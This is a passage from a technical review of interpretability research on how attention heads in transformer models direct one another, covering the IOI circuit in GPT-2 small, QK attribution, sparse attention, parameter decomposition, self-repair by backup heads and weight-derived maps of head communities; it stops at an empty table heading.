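The reply is more convincing as a warning against relying on that one test than as a defence of the MLP direction. The −8% result comes from replacing the whole MLP activation, so it does not depend on removing part of a direction. The layer could have two directions that both encode the order of the names and normally cancel out. The trained direction would then carry real information, as Wu and colleagues argue, but the layer would still not pass that information to the name movers in an ordinary run.

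The two sides also disagree about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues read the 4.2% of changed predictions as a failure to find any structure, and point to about 85% in their own work on another model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* defends the logit difference as a measure because several components usually contribute to the same task, so three that each move the model halfway to a tie would together change its answer.

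### Which channels hold up

The position signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers is the best-supported channel. When Merullo and colleagues swapped it between matched sentences, the logit difference fell by 97.5% and 35% of predictions changed. They compare this with two figures from the 2023 work, the −8% above and 111.5% for the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because the −8% came from replacing a whole MLP layer that does little, and a dormant pathway can also produce a large effect.

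A better check is to compare the channel with the heads it belongs to. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position signal in the full outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, the logit difference fell by 128%. The full outputs therefore have at least as large an effect as the channel, unlike in the MLP case, where the direction had a large effect but the whole layer had none. The S-inhibition heads also write to the residual stream, where the trained direction passed its own tests. All of these results would be an unlikely coincidence if the model did not use the pathway.

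*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* extends its argument to rank-one weight edits, so cutting a channel in the weights is not a separate safeguard. Removing one part of a sum can expose another part that it used to cancel. The traces by Franco and Crovella and the query analysis by Makelov and colleagues are safer in this respect because they break down scores and queries that the model computed on unaltered text. As is common in such analyses, though, a large contribution to a score may not affect the answer.

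The list-recall result is the most open to doubt. Merullo and colleagues searched a fixed range of settings that the heads may never produce, so the neat regions may reflect inputs that name mover 9.9 would respond to but never receives. Recording where the three heads' own outputs fall for lists of different lengths would help test this. If errors on long lists come from the channel, those outputs should lie in the wrong object's region when the model gives the wrong answer.

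## Explaining attention by features and weight components instead of heads

Experiments on channels usually start from a pair of heads that earlier work already linked. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 start from smaller units, either concepts the model represents or pieces of its weight matrices, and then identify which heads connect them. In principle, these methods could find a controller that is only part of a head or is spread across several heads.

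### What attribution graphs left out

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model reached one prediction. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations learned by a sparse autoencoder or a similar network. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts where it is active. Each edge gives the effect of one feature on another. The researchers who built the first graphs wanted these effects to be additive, so they recorded the model's attention patterns on the text and treated them as constants.

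Kamath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic show that an attribution graph can leave out why a model attends to one word and not another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, so the model answered "Sally" because it attended to that word, but the graph doesn't show why it attended there.

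A graph built with fixed attention patterns shows no query or key composition. In IOI, it would show "Mary" moving to the last token, but not how the S-inhibition heads contribute to that movement.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill the gap with a method they call QK attribution. An attention score is bilinear, or linear in both the query-side and the key-side vector. It therefore splits into a sum over pairs of features, just as Makelov and colleagues split one into pairs of facts about the sentence:

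```
x_d = Σ_i a_i f_i + rest_d          x_s = Σ_j b_j g_j + rest_s

score(d, s) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j)  +  terms that involve a rest
```

Here f_i and g_j are feature directions, a_i and b_j measure how active those features are, and each rest contains a constant bias and what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The split is exact if it includes the terms that contain a rest, but it is useful only if the features account for most of the score.

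Suppose a name-copying head has two features in its query at END: "a name comes next", with activation 2, and "John has repeated", with activation 1.5. The key at each name contains the feature "first name" with activation 1, and the key at the first "John" also contains "John" with activation 1. For the four possible pairs, in the order of the table below, suppose the head's QK matrix gives 1.5, 0, 0.2 and −2. Multiplying by the activations gives these terms:

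| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Term in Mary's score | Term in John's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a name comes next | first name | 3 | 3 |
| a name comes next | John | – | 0 |
| John has repeated | first name | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| John has repeated | John | – | −3 |
| Total | | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Mary's score is 3 higher than John's, so Mary gets about 20 times (e³) John's weight. If these are the only two tokens, Mary gets 95% of the attention and John gets 5%. Without the negative term, each would get half. The 0.3 makes no difference because it appears in both scores.

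The inhibition appears only in John's column, so someone who looked only at the terms in Mary's score would miss it, as with Franco and Crovella's traces. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that although their method computes the negative terms at every position, they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones, so a person has to look through them.

A large model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given edge. To find the relevant ones, Kamath and colleagues compute how much each head contributes to an edge, which they call its head loading. For a feature v with activation a at source s, and a feature v′ with activation a′ at destination d, it is

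```
loading of head h = a a′ · A_h(d, s) · v′ᵀ W_OV,h v
```

This is manageable only if the features are in neighbouring layers. A signal between features further apart can pass through many successive heads, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through one head at a time. With this approach, effects through the MLPs are no longer guaranteed to add up, and an edge may hold only for the prompt under study.

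### Feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the name "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The largest terms in their scores suggest that these heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

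Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it.

A single attention score can also combine several independent reasons to attend. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", the feature "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query matches the same feature in the key. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak. The constant bias in the query also interacts with name features in the key and adds to the score, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query contains. The IOI name movers need the same kind of tendency.

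The clearest negative terms come from a different task, in which Haiku answers yes or no to whether bananas are a given color. It answers "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. Two sets of heads attend from the color word back to "banana". In "concordance heads", the pair yellow and banana raises the attention score and the pair red and banana lowers it. In "discordance heads", the signs are reversed. Concordance heads write features that lead to "Yes", and discordance heads write features that lead to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the color of bananas and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

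When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of even one such head could reverse the answer. The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. They may therefore have the fairly general function of checking whether two things fit together, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they determine where other heads attend.

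QK attribution can also fail to trace a computation back to its start. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads that fetch the letter "B" attend to features that mark a correct answer, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice reply. Kamath and colleagues could not determine how the model computed that "1945" was correct, because the relevant inputs were in the part of the activations that their autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

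Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a label drawn from the texts where a feature is active need not describe the feature's effect on the model. Without using any text, they multiply each feature's direction by the next layer's query and key matrices to show how the feature would change what a position attends to and how strongly it attracts attention. In the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, features take part in attention most in the middle layers. Liu and Deng also found that only about a quarter of features in two sizes of Gemma 2 promote a coherent group of words, though this share depends on cutoffs that they set partly by inspection. A feature can affect attention without corresponding to any recognisable word. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the experiment on the keys connects the feature to attention, which the label alone could not have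 done.

### Training a model to attend less

If too many heads carry each edge, one can also change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took trained models and trained them further to use as few attention links as possible. They gave each pair of positions in each head a gate that is either open or closed:

```
gate(d, s) = 1 with probability σ(q_dᵀ k_s), otherwise 0
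output(d)  = Σ_s gate(d, s) A(d, s) W_OV x_s
```

The function σ turns the dot product of query and key into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss on ordinary text below a target. Whenever the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases.

GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its attention links at a target loss of 3.50, compared with 3.48 before. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44% at a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 before. In the sparse GPT-2, a head at a given position usually attends to nothing.

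The sparse models also had smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effect on a task and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For copying a string of letters, the number fell from 61 in the original model to 9 in the sparse one. Across all tasks, including IOI, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The ranking may explain some of the difference, because heads that can replace one another have small individual effects, which would inflate the original model's count.

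For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the attribution graph of the sparse GPT-2 connects a group of features for "large" to the prediction "small". Five key-query pairs, in five late heads, carry 80% of this attribution. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last token in parallel. In the original model, it takes more than forty heads to carry the same share.

Draye and colleagues say this agrees with an experiment by Kamath and colleagues on the French for "the opposite of 'small'". In both Haiku and the sparse GPT-2, attention heads turn a word into its opposite, but the features that direct the heads differ. In Haiku, weakening "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict synonyms of "small". In the sparse GPT-2, "opposite" features act mainly on the keys, and the queries depend mostly on the quotation marks.

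The five pairs show that GPT-2's architecture can complete the sentence with a few parallel heads. They are weaker evidence that the original GPT-2 does so underneath its forty heads, because the extra training could have changed the method. Like the gates in *Step 3.5 Flash*, these gates give an earlier head another way to suppress a later one. A signal that lowers all of the later head's scores equally has no effect in ordinary attention, but here it closes the head's gates.

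### Taking the weights apart

Features describe what a model represents, while the computation itself happens in the weights. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into many simple components:

```
W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ
```

Each component reads along v_c and writes along u_c, like the parts of a singular value decomposition. A singular value decomposition depends only on the weights, while parameter decomposition learns its directions by running the model on text. Parameter decomposition also allows many more components than the matrix has dimensions, and favours solutions in which the model needs only a few of them at each token.

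*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for what "needs" means. A second network estimates how important each component is at each token. Training then removes the components rated unimportant, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It removes them in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. If two components cancel out on some text, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the predictions, so both have to count as important. This addresses a problem from the dispute over patching directions, where an experiment could expose a pathway that something else normally cancels.

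A model usually stores the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same with the key, value and output matrices. A single component can therefore belong to one head or several.

### Name suppression from head 8.6

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) used a version of the idea that needs less compute on GPT-2 small. Their components only have to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, and each one switches on and off together with a feature of the residual stream. They split the model's 72 attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components and looked for the IOI circuit on a single prompt, the standard one about Mary and John.

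| Head | Components | Active on | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | output 224 | repeated names and other tokens | among its strongest links to head 8.6's values |
| Induction head 5.5 | output 228 | tokens in repeated sequences | among its strongest links to head 8.6's values |
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | query 14, key 101 | prepositions; names and pronouns, especially repeated ones | deleting the pair greatly reduces attention to the second "John" |
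| S-inhibition head 8.6 | output 223 | no separate label; suppresses certain names | among head 8.6's strongest links to the query of head 9.6 |
| Name mover 9.6 | queries 122 and 254, key 293 | contexts involving people; names | deleting these moves attention away from "Mary" |

Most of the table reproduces links that Wang and colleagues had found between whole heads. The third row adds a possible reason why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which they had been unable to explain. For head 8.6, Cao and colleagues suggest that a query for prepositions, formed at the final "to", matches a key that responds more to repeated names than to new ones.

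They also found that head 8.6's output components have different downstream effects. The component with the largest estimated effect on the logit difference promotes female pronouns, but it contributes little to head 9.6's query. Three others contribute more: component 223, one that promotes male pronouns, and one that is active when a name is due. The same three contribute to the query of negative head 11.10. So the term "inhibition head" describes some of head 8.6's components better than others.

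It is less certain that component 223 inhibits attention than that it is linked to head 9.6. Cao and colleagues calculated how strongly the component's output lines up with what head 9.6's query components read, and compared it only with the other outputs of head 8.6. They then examined the queries' effect on attention to "Mary". Their measure of how a query and a key component interact ignores the sign, so it can't distinguish attraction from inhibition. Confirming that component 223 turns attention away from "John" would require deleting it alone and checking whether head 9.6's attention to the first "John" rises.

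Using a single prompt causes a further problem, because Mary and John differ in gender. The most important components in head 9.6 promote female names and suppress male ones, and Cao and colleagues found none specific to "Mary". A preference for female names gives the right answer here but wouldn't help the model choose between Mary and Anna. Wang and colleagues, however, showed across their templates that the name movers copy individual names. So either the components are too coarse to explain how the head copies names, or the prompt has highlighted a side effect of gender.

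### Looking back one token, in several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a language model they had trained, with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. In layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero), head 1 is an obvious previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token quite often.

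One query component and one key component turned out to be responsible across heads. They are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they carry almost no information about the words. What varies is the distance. The model uses rotary position embeddings, so for a query component u_Q and a key component u_K in head h the interaction is proportional to

```
u_Q,hᵀ R_τ u_K,h
```

where R_τ is the rotation for a distance of τ tokens. In several heads, this is large for small distances and weak or negative for long ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Deleting any other query component made no visible difference.

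Each head may carry a different part of the information about the previous token, though Bushnaq and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. They compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary, and found about as much overlap as expected by chance, or slightly less. The directions that the heads write to overlapped slightly more than expected by chance, and two of the heads had OV matrices that were more alike than random ones.

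The finding could mean that the layer has one mechanism for looking back that happens to run through several heads, or that several heads have each learned to look back in much the same way. The method favours the first description because it penalises the number of components in use, and one component that serves five heads incurs a smaller penalty than five that are always active together. The deletion experiment doesn't show which description is right, since the deleted component spans the heads by construction.

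Another query component is less spread out, sitting mostly in head 3 with a smaller part in head 5. It is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems" and matches keys at "it" and "there", which helps the model recognise phrases like "there is". The always-active query component also works with a second key component that marks punctuation and line breaks. For this pair, some heads attend to nearby marks and one attends to marks far back. Functions therefore vary in how many heads they use, from one to most of a layer, and the same head can take part in several.

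In other models, previous-token heads seem to respond to certain kinds of words as well as to position, at least in the texts examined. In GPT-2 small's head 4.11, Cao and colleagues found components that are active on nearly every token of the prompt, but the attention from "went" to "John" changed most when they deleted components for names and for words that follow names. In Haiku, the heads that link "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt" produce high attention scores when the query represents a first name and the key represents a title.

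### How good the components are

These findings all depend on whether the learned parts correspond to something the model uses. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposed model has a loss of 2.72 with every component switched on, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. With only the components that have any estimated importance at each token, the loss is 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. These components therefore leave out a substantial part of what the model learned.

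The decomposition also meets the strict standard only partly, because removing unimportant components does more damage the longer one searches for the worst combination. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust to the longer search, but they argue that complete robustness would be too much to ask.

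More encouragingly, the number of components in use doesn't depend much on how many are available. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number available from half to four times the original, about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use. By contrast, the number of features in use in transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLPs, grew roughly in proportion to the number available, as broad features split into narrower ones. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that guards against such splitting and report many components for "token after a name", only a few of which matter in IOI.

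Different methods can give very different results on the same weights. In one test, a language model has to pick the odd one out of five texts, four of which activate a component. Random guessing would score 20%. For an attention output matrix in the open model Qwen-3-8B, Cao and colleagues' components scored 57% and those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 22%. Bushnaq and colleagues had scored well on their own small model after discarding components with very low importance, but the same filter raised the Qwen score only to 26%.

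Components that are easy to label can still be hard to edit without affecting other features. Cao and colleagues deleted the components most responsible for a chosen feature and measured how much of the total change in feature activity fell on that feature. In the Qwen matrix, the share was only 5.3%, though this was nearly seven times the share for random deletions.

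## The case that control is shared among many heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, they were surprised that the logit difference in the indirect object identification (IOI) task fell by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, including some that contribute almost nothing when the name movers are present.

If the model can lose its three main copying heads and barely change its answer, any account that assigns a job to a few named heads is harder to defend. Perhaps the model could also lose the heads that direct attention with little effect. If control is shared, many heads each shift attention a little and can partly replace one another. A study that identifies a few controlling heads would then have found only the ones that had the largest effect on its prompts.

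### The backup heads

To find the replacements, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching to the logits with the name movers removed. The S-inhibition heads, which normally act through other heads' attention, now raised the logit difference directly. Eight more heads, none of which belonged to another class, had an effect above 2%. Wang and colleagues called these the backup name mover heads.

These heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend and write much as name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John".

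Wang and colleagues also took heads out of their 26-head circuit one after another, without putting any back.

| Next head removed | Behaviour in the intact model | Logit difference afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | like a name mover | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | 1.49 |
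| 10.1 | like a name mover | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | favours John | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" | 0.81 |

The logit difference declines in small steps as heads are removed, and no single backup head accounts for most of the decline. Removing the last name mover, 9.6, raised the logit difference slightly. Among the backup heads, removing 11.2 lowered it most, though this head favours the wrong name when the model is intact. Removing the heads in a different order would probably have changed these effects, because each one depends on which heads had already been removed.

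### A test for missing heads

A circuit can match the model's performance and still omit half of the components that do the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that has two identical sub-circuits and answers correctly if either one works. A circuit containing only one of them would perform as well as the model. Removing that sub-circuit from both the circuit and the model would reveal the omission, because the circuit would have nothing left while the model would still answer correctly.

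This is the idea behind their completeness criterion. For every set K of heads in the circuit C, they compare the circuit without K to the full model M without K:

```
incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|
```

F is the mean logit difference, as before. The two sides differ only in the heads outside the circuit, which have average outputs on the left and work normally on the right. A large value therefore means that these heads affect the answer once K is removed, whether or not they affected it before.

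A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K. They drew sets at random, removed whole classes of heads, and ran a greedy search that built K up one head at a time. Each step of the search drew ten random heads from the circuit and added the one that scored worst for the circuit. (The main text describes that score as the incompleteness itself. The printed algorithm instead picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own performance. If that is the version they ran, a direct search could turn up worse sets.)

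Wang and colleagues call the values for random sets and whole classes small, but the value for the name movers seems too large for that description. Without the name movers, the full model falls 5% to about 3.38, while the circuit scores 2.11, so the gap should be about 1.3, more than a third of the original logit difference.

The greedy search found sets of heads on which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mix heads from several classes. One of the smallest contains negative head 10.7, induction head 5.5 and both previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets and left them for later work. The simpler 13-head circuit did about equally badly under the same search, so adding 13 more heads, including the backup heads, did not fix the worst cases.

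Heads outside the circuit can matter a great deal for IOI, but only after particular combinations of other heads are removed. Several of the sets contain induction and previous-token heads, which help supply the position signal, so the model may have other sources for that signal. But the test measures only the logit difference, so it cannot confirm that the outside heads act by redirecting attention.

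### How the model compensates

McDougall and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in their study of copy suppression. They removed the name movers and measured how much each later head contributed directly to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). A head's share of the repair is its change divided by the total change:

```
share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)
```

A head can account for a large share of the repair without ever helping the right answer. Suppose the negative heads contribute −1.5 before the removal and −0.7 after it, while the backup heads go from 0.2 to 1.2. The negative heads still favour John, but they account for 0.8 of the total change of 1.8, or 44% of the repair. In GPT-2 small, negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 together actually accounted for 39%, and other later heads, including the backup heads, accounted for the rest.

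Both kinds of head respond to the name movers through query composition, but in opposite directions.

| Later heads | Attention to "Mary" when name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative heads | rises | lowers her logit | they attend less and suppress less |
| Backup heads | falls | raises her logit | they attend more and copy more |

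McDougall and colleagues found this difference in the weights as well. They took the query composition product for a name mover and a later head and put the same name in at both ends, again using the first MLP's output as the name's vector e:

```
e_Maryᵀ W_OV,moverᵀ W_QK,later e_Mary
```

For names in general, the product tends to be positive when the later head is a negative head and negative when it is a backup head.

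The later heads compute their attention from the residual stream, so their queries change when the name movers' output is missing. No part of the model has to detect the loss. Self-repair is thus a side effect of links that are also active in the intact model, where the name movers reduce the backup heads' attention to "Mary", much as the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". In their query analysis, Makelov and colleagues found the same relationship among the name movers. Output from heads 9.6 and 9.9 lowers head 10.0's attention to "Mary", so 10.0 is partly a backup for the other two.

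These links are good evidence for shared control. The name movers mainly produce an answer, but they also set the attention of at least the backup heads, the negative heads and one other name mover. A search for heads that mainly direct attention would miss them.

It is unclear which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. Removing the name movers changes the queries of later heads, and McDougall and colleagues took out the part of that change along Mary's direction in the unembedding matrix. This made little difference to most backup heads, so they seem to respond to something else in the output. The 39% figure comes from a single task, and the split may differ on others.

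The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 is one layer above 10.7 and has less to suppress once 10.7 has acted, so removing 10.7 makes it suppress more. To isolate this link on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues removed 10.7's influence on later components but kept its direct effect on the logits. If this account is right, the model should then suppress repeated words twice, because 10.7 still lowers their logits while 11.10 acts as if 10.7 had not. The loss rose, but only about half as much when they left the connection from 10.7 to 11.10 intact. The KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was nearly the same in both versions, which they found surprising and did not explain.

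McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda studied it further in 2024. Its origin is not settled. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, which trains the model not to rely on any one of them. But McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the part of self-repair that works through copy suppression.

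### Roles that depend on the other heads

Removing one head at a time can miss substitutes, and testing every combination is impossible. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, get around this by fitting all the heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number g between 0 and 1, and leave the model's own weights alone. They then adjust the gates by gradient descent to minimise

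```
loss = −Σ log P(correct text) − λ Σ_h σ⁻¹(g_h)
```

The first term rewards good performance on the task. In the second, σ⁻¹ increases with g and is clipped to keep its pressure on the gates slight. This pressure matters for heads with no effect on the task, whose gates would otherwise stay where they were. A positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them shut. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates without the pressure, then refit them from that starting point, once with a positive λ and once with a negative one. They use the results, G⁺ and G⁻, to assign each head one of three roles.

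| Role | Gate under pressure to open (G⁺) | Gate under pressure to close (G⁻) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, on tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. As a check, they opened and closed individual gates while leaving the others at their G⁺ values. Closing the highest-scoring facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, closing interfering heads made it more likely, and closing irrelevant heads had almost no effect.

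On average, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating for syntax (25.6%) and common sense (27.4%), and close to two thirds were irrelevant. For mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating. So far this resembles an ordinary division between heads that matter for a task and heads that don't.

Nam and colleagues fitted each combination of model and task ten times with different random seeds. They found that 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but far fewer had the same role in all ten. For syntax, no model had more than 1.5% of its heads facilitating in every run. For common sense, the figure was below 5% in three models and 18.7% in the largest, and for mathematics it ranged from 18.3% to 38.3%.

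In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were labeled as facilitating syntax in at least one run, and 57.2% were labeled as interfering with it in at least one. These add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of the heads received both labels.

The model was identical in all ten runs, so no head changed its behaviour between them, but the fitting settled on different combinations of heads. If two heads can each do a certain job alone, the pressure to close gates shuts one and leaves the other open, and which one stays open may depend on chance. The method then labels one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, and the next run may swap the labels, so a head labelled irrelevant can be one that is merely replaceable. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sparse sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, with little overlap between them, and that a head's role depends on which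 others are active.

This extends the point about backup heads to newer models and to tasks that don't depend on templates, but it is less direct evidence about attention control. A gate scales everything a head writes, so the scores don't distinguish a head that redirects other heads from one that writes to the logits. A closed gate also replaces the head's output with zero, a crude form of ablation that Wang and colleagues found noisy.

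### A map drawn from the weights

If control is spread over many heads, there should be many possible links between them. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures all of them in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, without running any text through them. (Richard Wang is not the lead author of the IOI study.) The map also covers individual MLP neurons and the matrices that encode tokens and produce logits, for a total of 633 million possible links in GPT-2 small, 28,512 of them between heads.

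For two heads, the measure is the composition score from the first section, here called the coupling coefficient C. Its square can be written as a weighted average:

```
C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos²θ_kl
```

Here θ_kl is the angle between the k-th direction that the later head reads and the l-th direction that the earlier head writes. The weights p_k and q_l are the fractions of each head's total amplification that fall on those directions, so each set adds up to 1.

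This form makes it easy to find the level expected by chance. The squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a randomly oriented vector each averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of such terms, so its chance level is 1/d as well, whatever the weights. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036. Richard Wang also derives the exact variance of C² when one head's directions are rotated at random, and uses it to express each link as a number of standard deviations from chance:

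```
z = (C² − 1/d) / (standard deviation of C²)
```

The rotation preserves how strongly each head amplifies its directions. When both heads in a pair concentrate on a few directions, their chance scores therefore vary more widely, and the pair needs a higher C² to stand out. This answers part of Yamagiwa and colleagues' objection to the composition score.

Head pairs with z of 2 or more are "super-coupled", and those with z of −2 or less are "avoidant". The table gives the share of pairs in each group.

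| Model | Key composition: coupled / avoidant | Query composition: coupled / avoidant | Value composition: coupled / avoidant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small before training | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Depending on the model, 70% to 89% of head pairs are far from chance, averaged over the three types of composition. In every model, coupled pairs outnumber avoidant ones in query and key composition, the two routes by which one head can redirect another. If only a few heads could influence attention, most pairs would probably lie near chance.

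The two heads in an avoidant pair use directions closer to perpendicular than chance would produce, so the earlier head has less influence on the later one, whether to strengthen or suppress it. Inhibiting pairs would be among the coupled pairs, not the avoidant ones, because the score has no sign.

During training, models learn to couple components before they learn which ones to keep apart, a pattern called avoidance. In Pythia-160m, 61% of pairs for key composition and 73% for query composition were already coupled after 1,000 steps, and practically none were avoidant. The avoidant share for key composition then reached 17% by step 4,000 and 27% by the end. For value composition, it rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 63%. Pythia-2.8B followed the same order more slowly, and its avoidant share for value composition rose from 0% to 9% and finally to 50%. Nobody knows why value composition ends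 up mostly avoidant.

The map also varies by layer. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to couple with heads one to three layers above them, while heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly do not couple with one another. Yet the links behind self-repair in IOI run between heads in layers 9 to 11, so a few connections can evidently matter a great deal even where most pairs do not couple.

### Communities of heads

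Nearly half of all links count as coupled, too many for a readable diagram, so Richard Wang compares each link with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. He keeps only the outliers, using a procedure designed to hold false positives to 5%. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 1,051 links between heads. These links reach further than one might expect, joining about 6% of pairs in neighbouring layers and 14% of pairs ten layers apart.

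A standard algorithm then divides the linked heads into communities with more links inside them than between them. It finds five communities, of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, and each spans at least eight of the 12 layers. The boundaries vary somewhat with the random seed. When Richard Wang repeated the procedure ten times with different seeds, one run found six communities, and the other nine matched the original division with an average score of 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance.

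One community of 30 heads contains the five heads that most clearly show induction on random text. It also contains previous-token head 4.11 and name movers 9.6 and 9.9, but never the third name mover, 10.0. The algorithm that grouped the heads used only the weights, so it recovered part of the known circuits without any information about induction or indirect object identification (IOI).

Richard Wang tested whether the community works as a unit by removing it and measuring how well the model could still copy. The test text is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second, and the difference, 12.40, is the gain from induction. He removed heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then repeated the test by removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community.

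| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Share of induction lost | Median for matched random sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The 24 less well-known members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Head 4.11 and those 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

By this measure, the five known induction heads account for well under two thirds of the ability, and the whole community for nearly all of it. Richard Wang attributes the difference to redundant mechanisms in the other members, each of which matters little on its own.

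In the middle rows, removing head 4.11 lowers performance by 1.9% and removing the 24 others lowers it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 lowers it by 72.9%. This pattern suggests that head 4.11 and the others can substitute for each other, as in the imaginary model with two sub-circuits. The simplest explanation is that other members of the community can supply information about the preceding token when 4.11 is gone.

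Those 25 heads and the five induction heads are related differently. Removing either group is very damaging, and the two losses add up to far more than 100%. This happens when one group depends on the other, as induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Part of the gap between 60.8% and 94.7% may come from removing input that any remaining induction heads need. A chain of specialised heads, with spares at each stage, could produce all of these numbers.

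Other models give a more extreme version of the result, and in some of them the comparison with random heads breaks down.

| Model | Heads in the community | Loss without five induction heads | Loss without the community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
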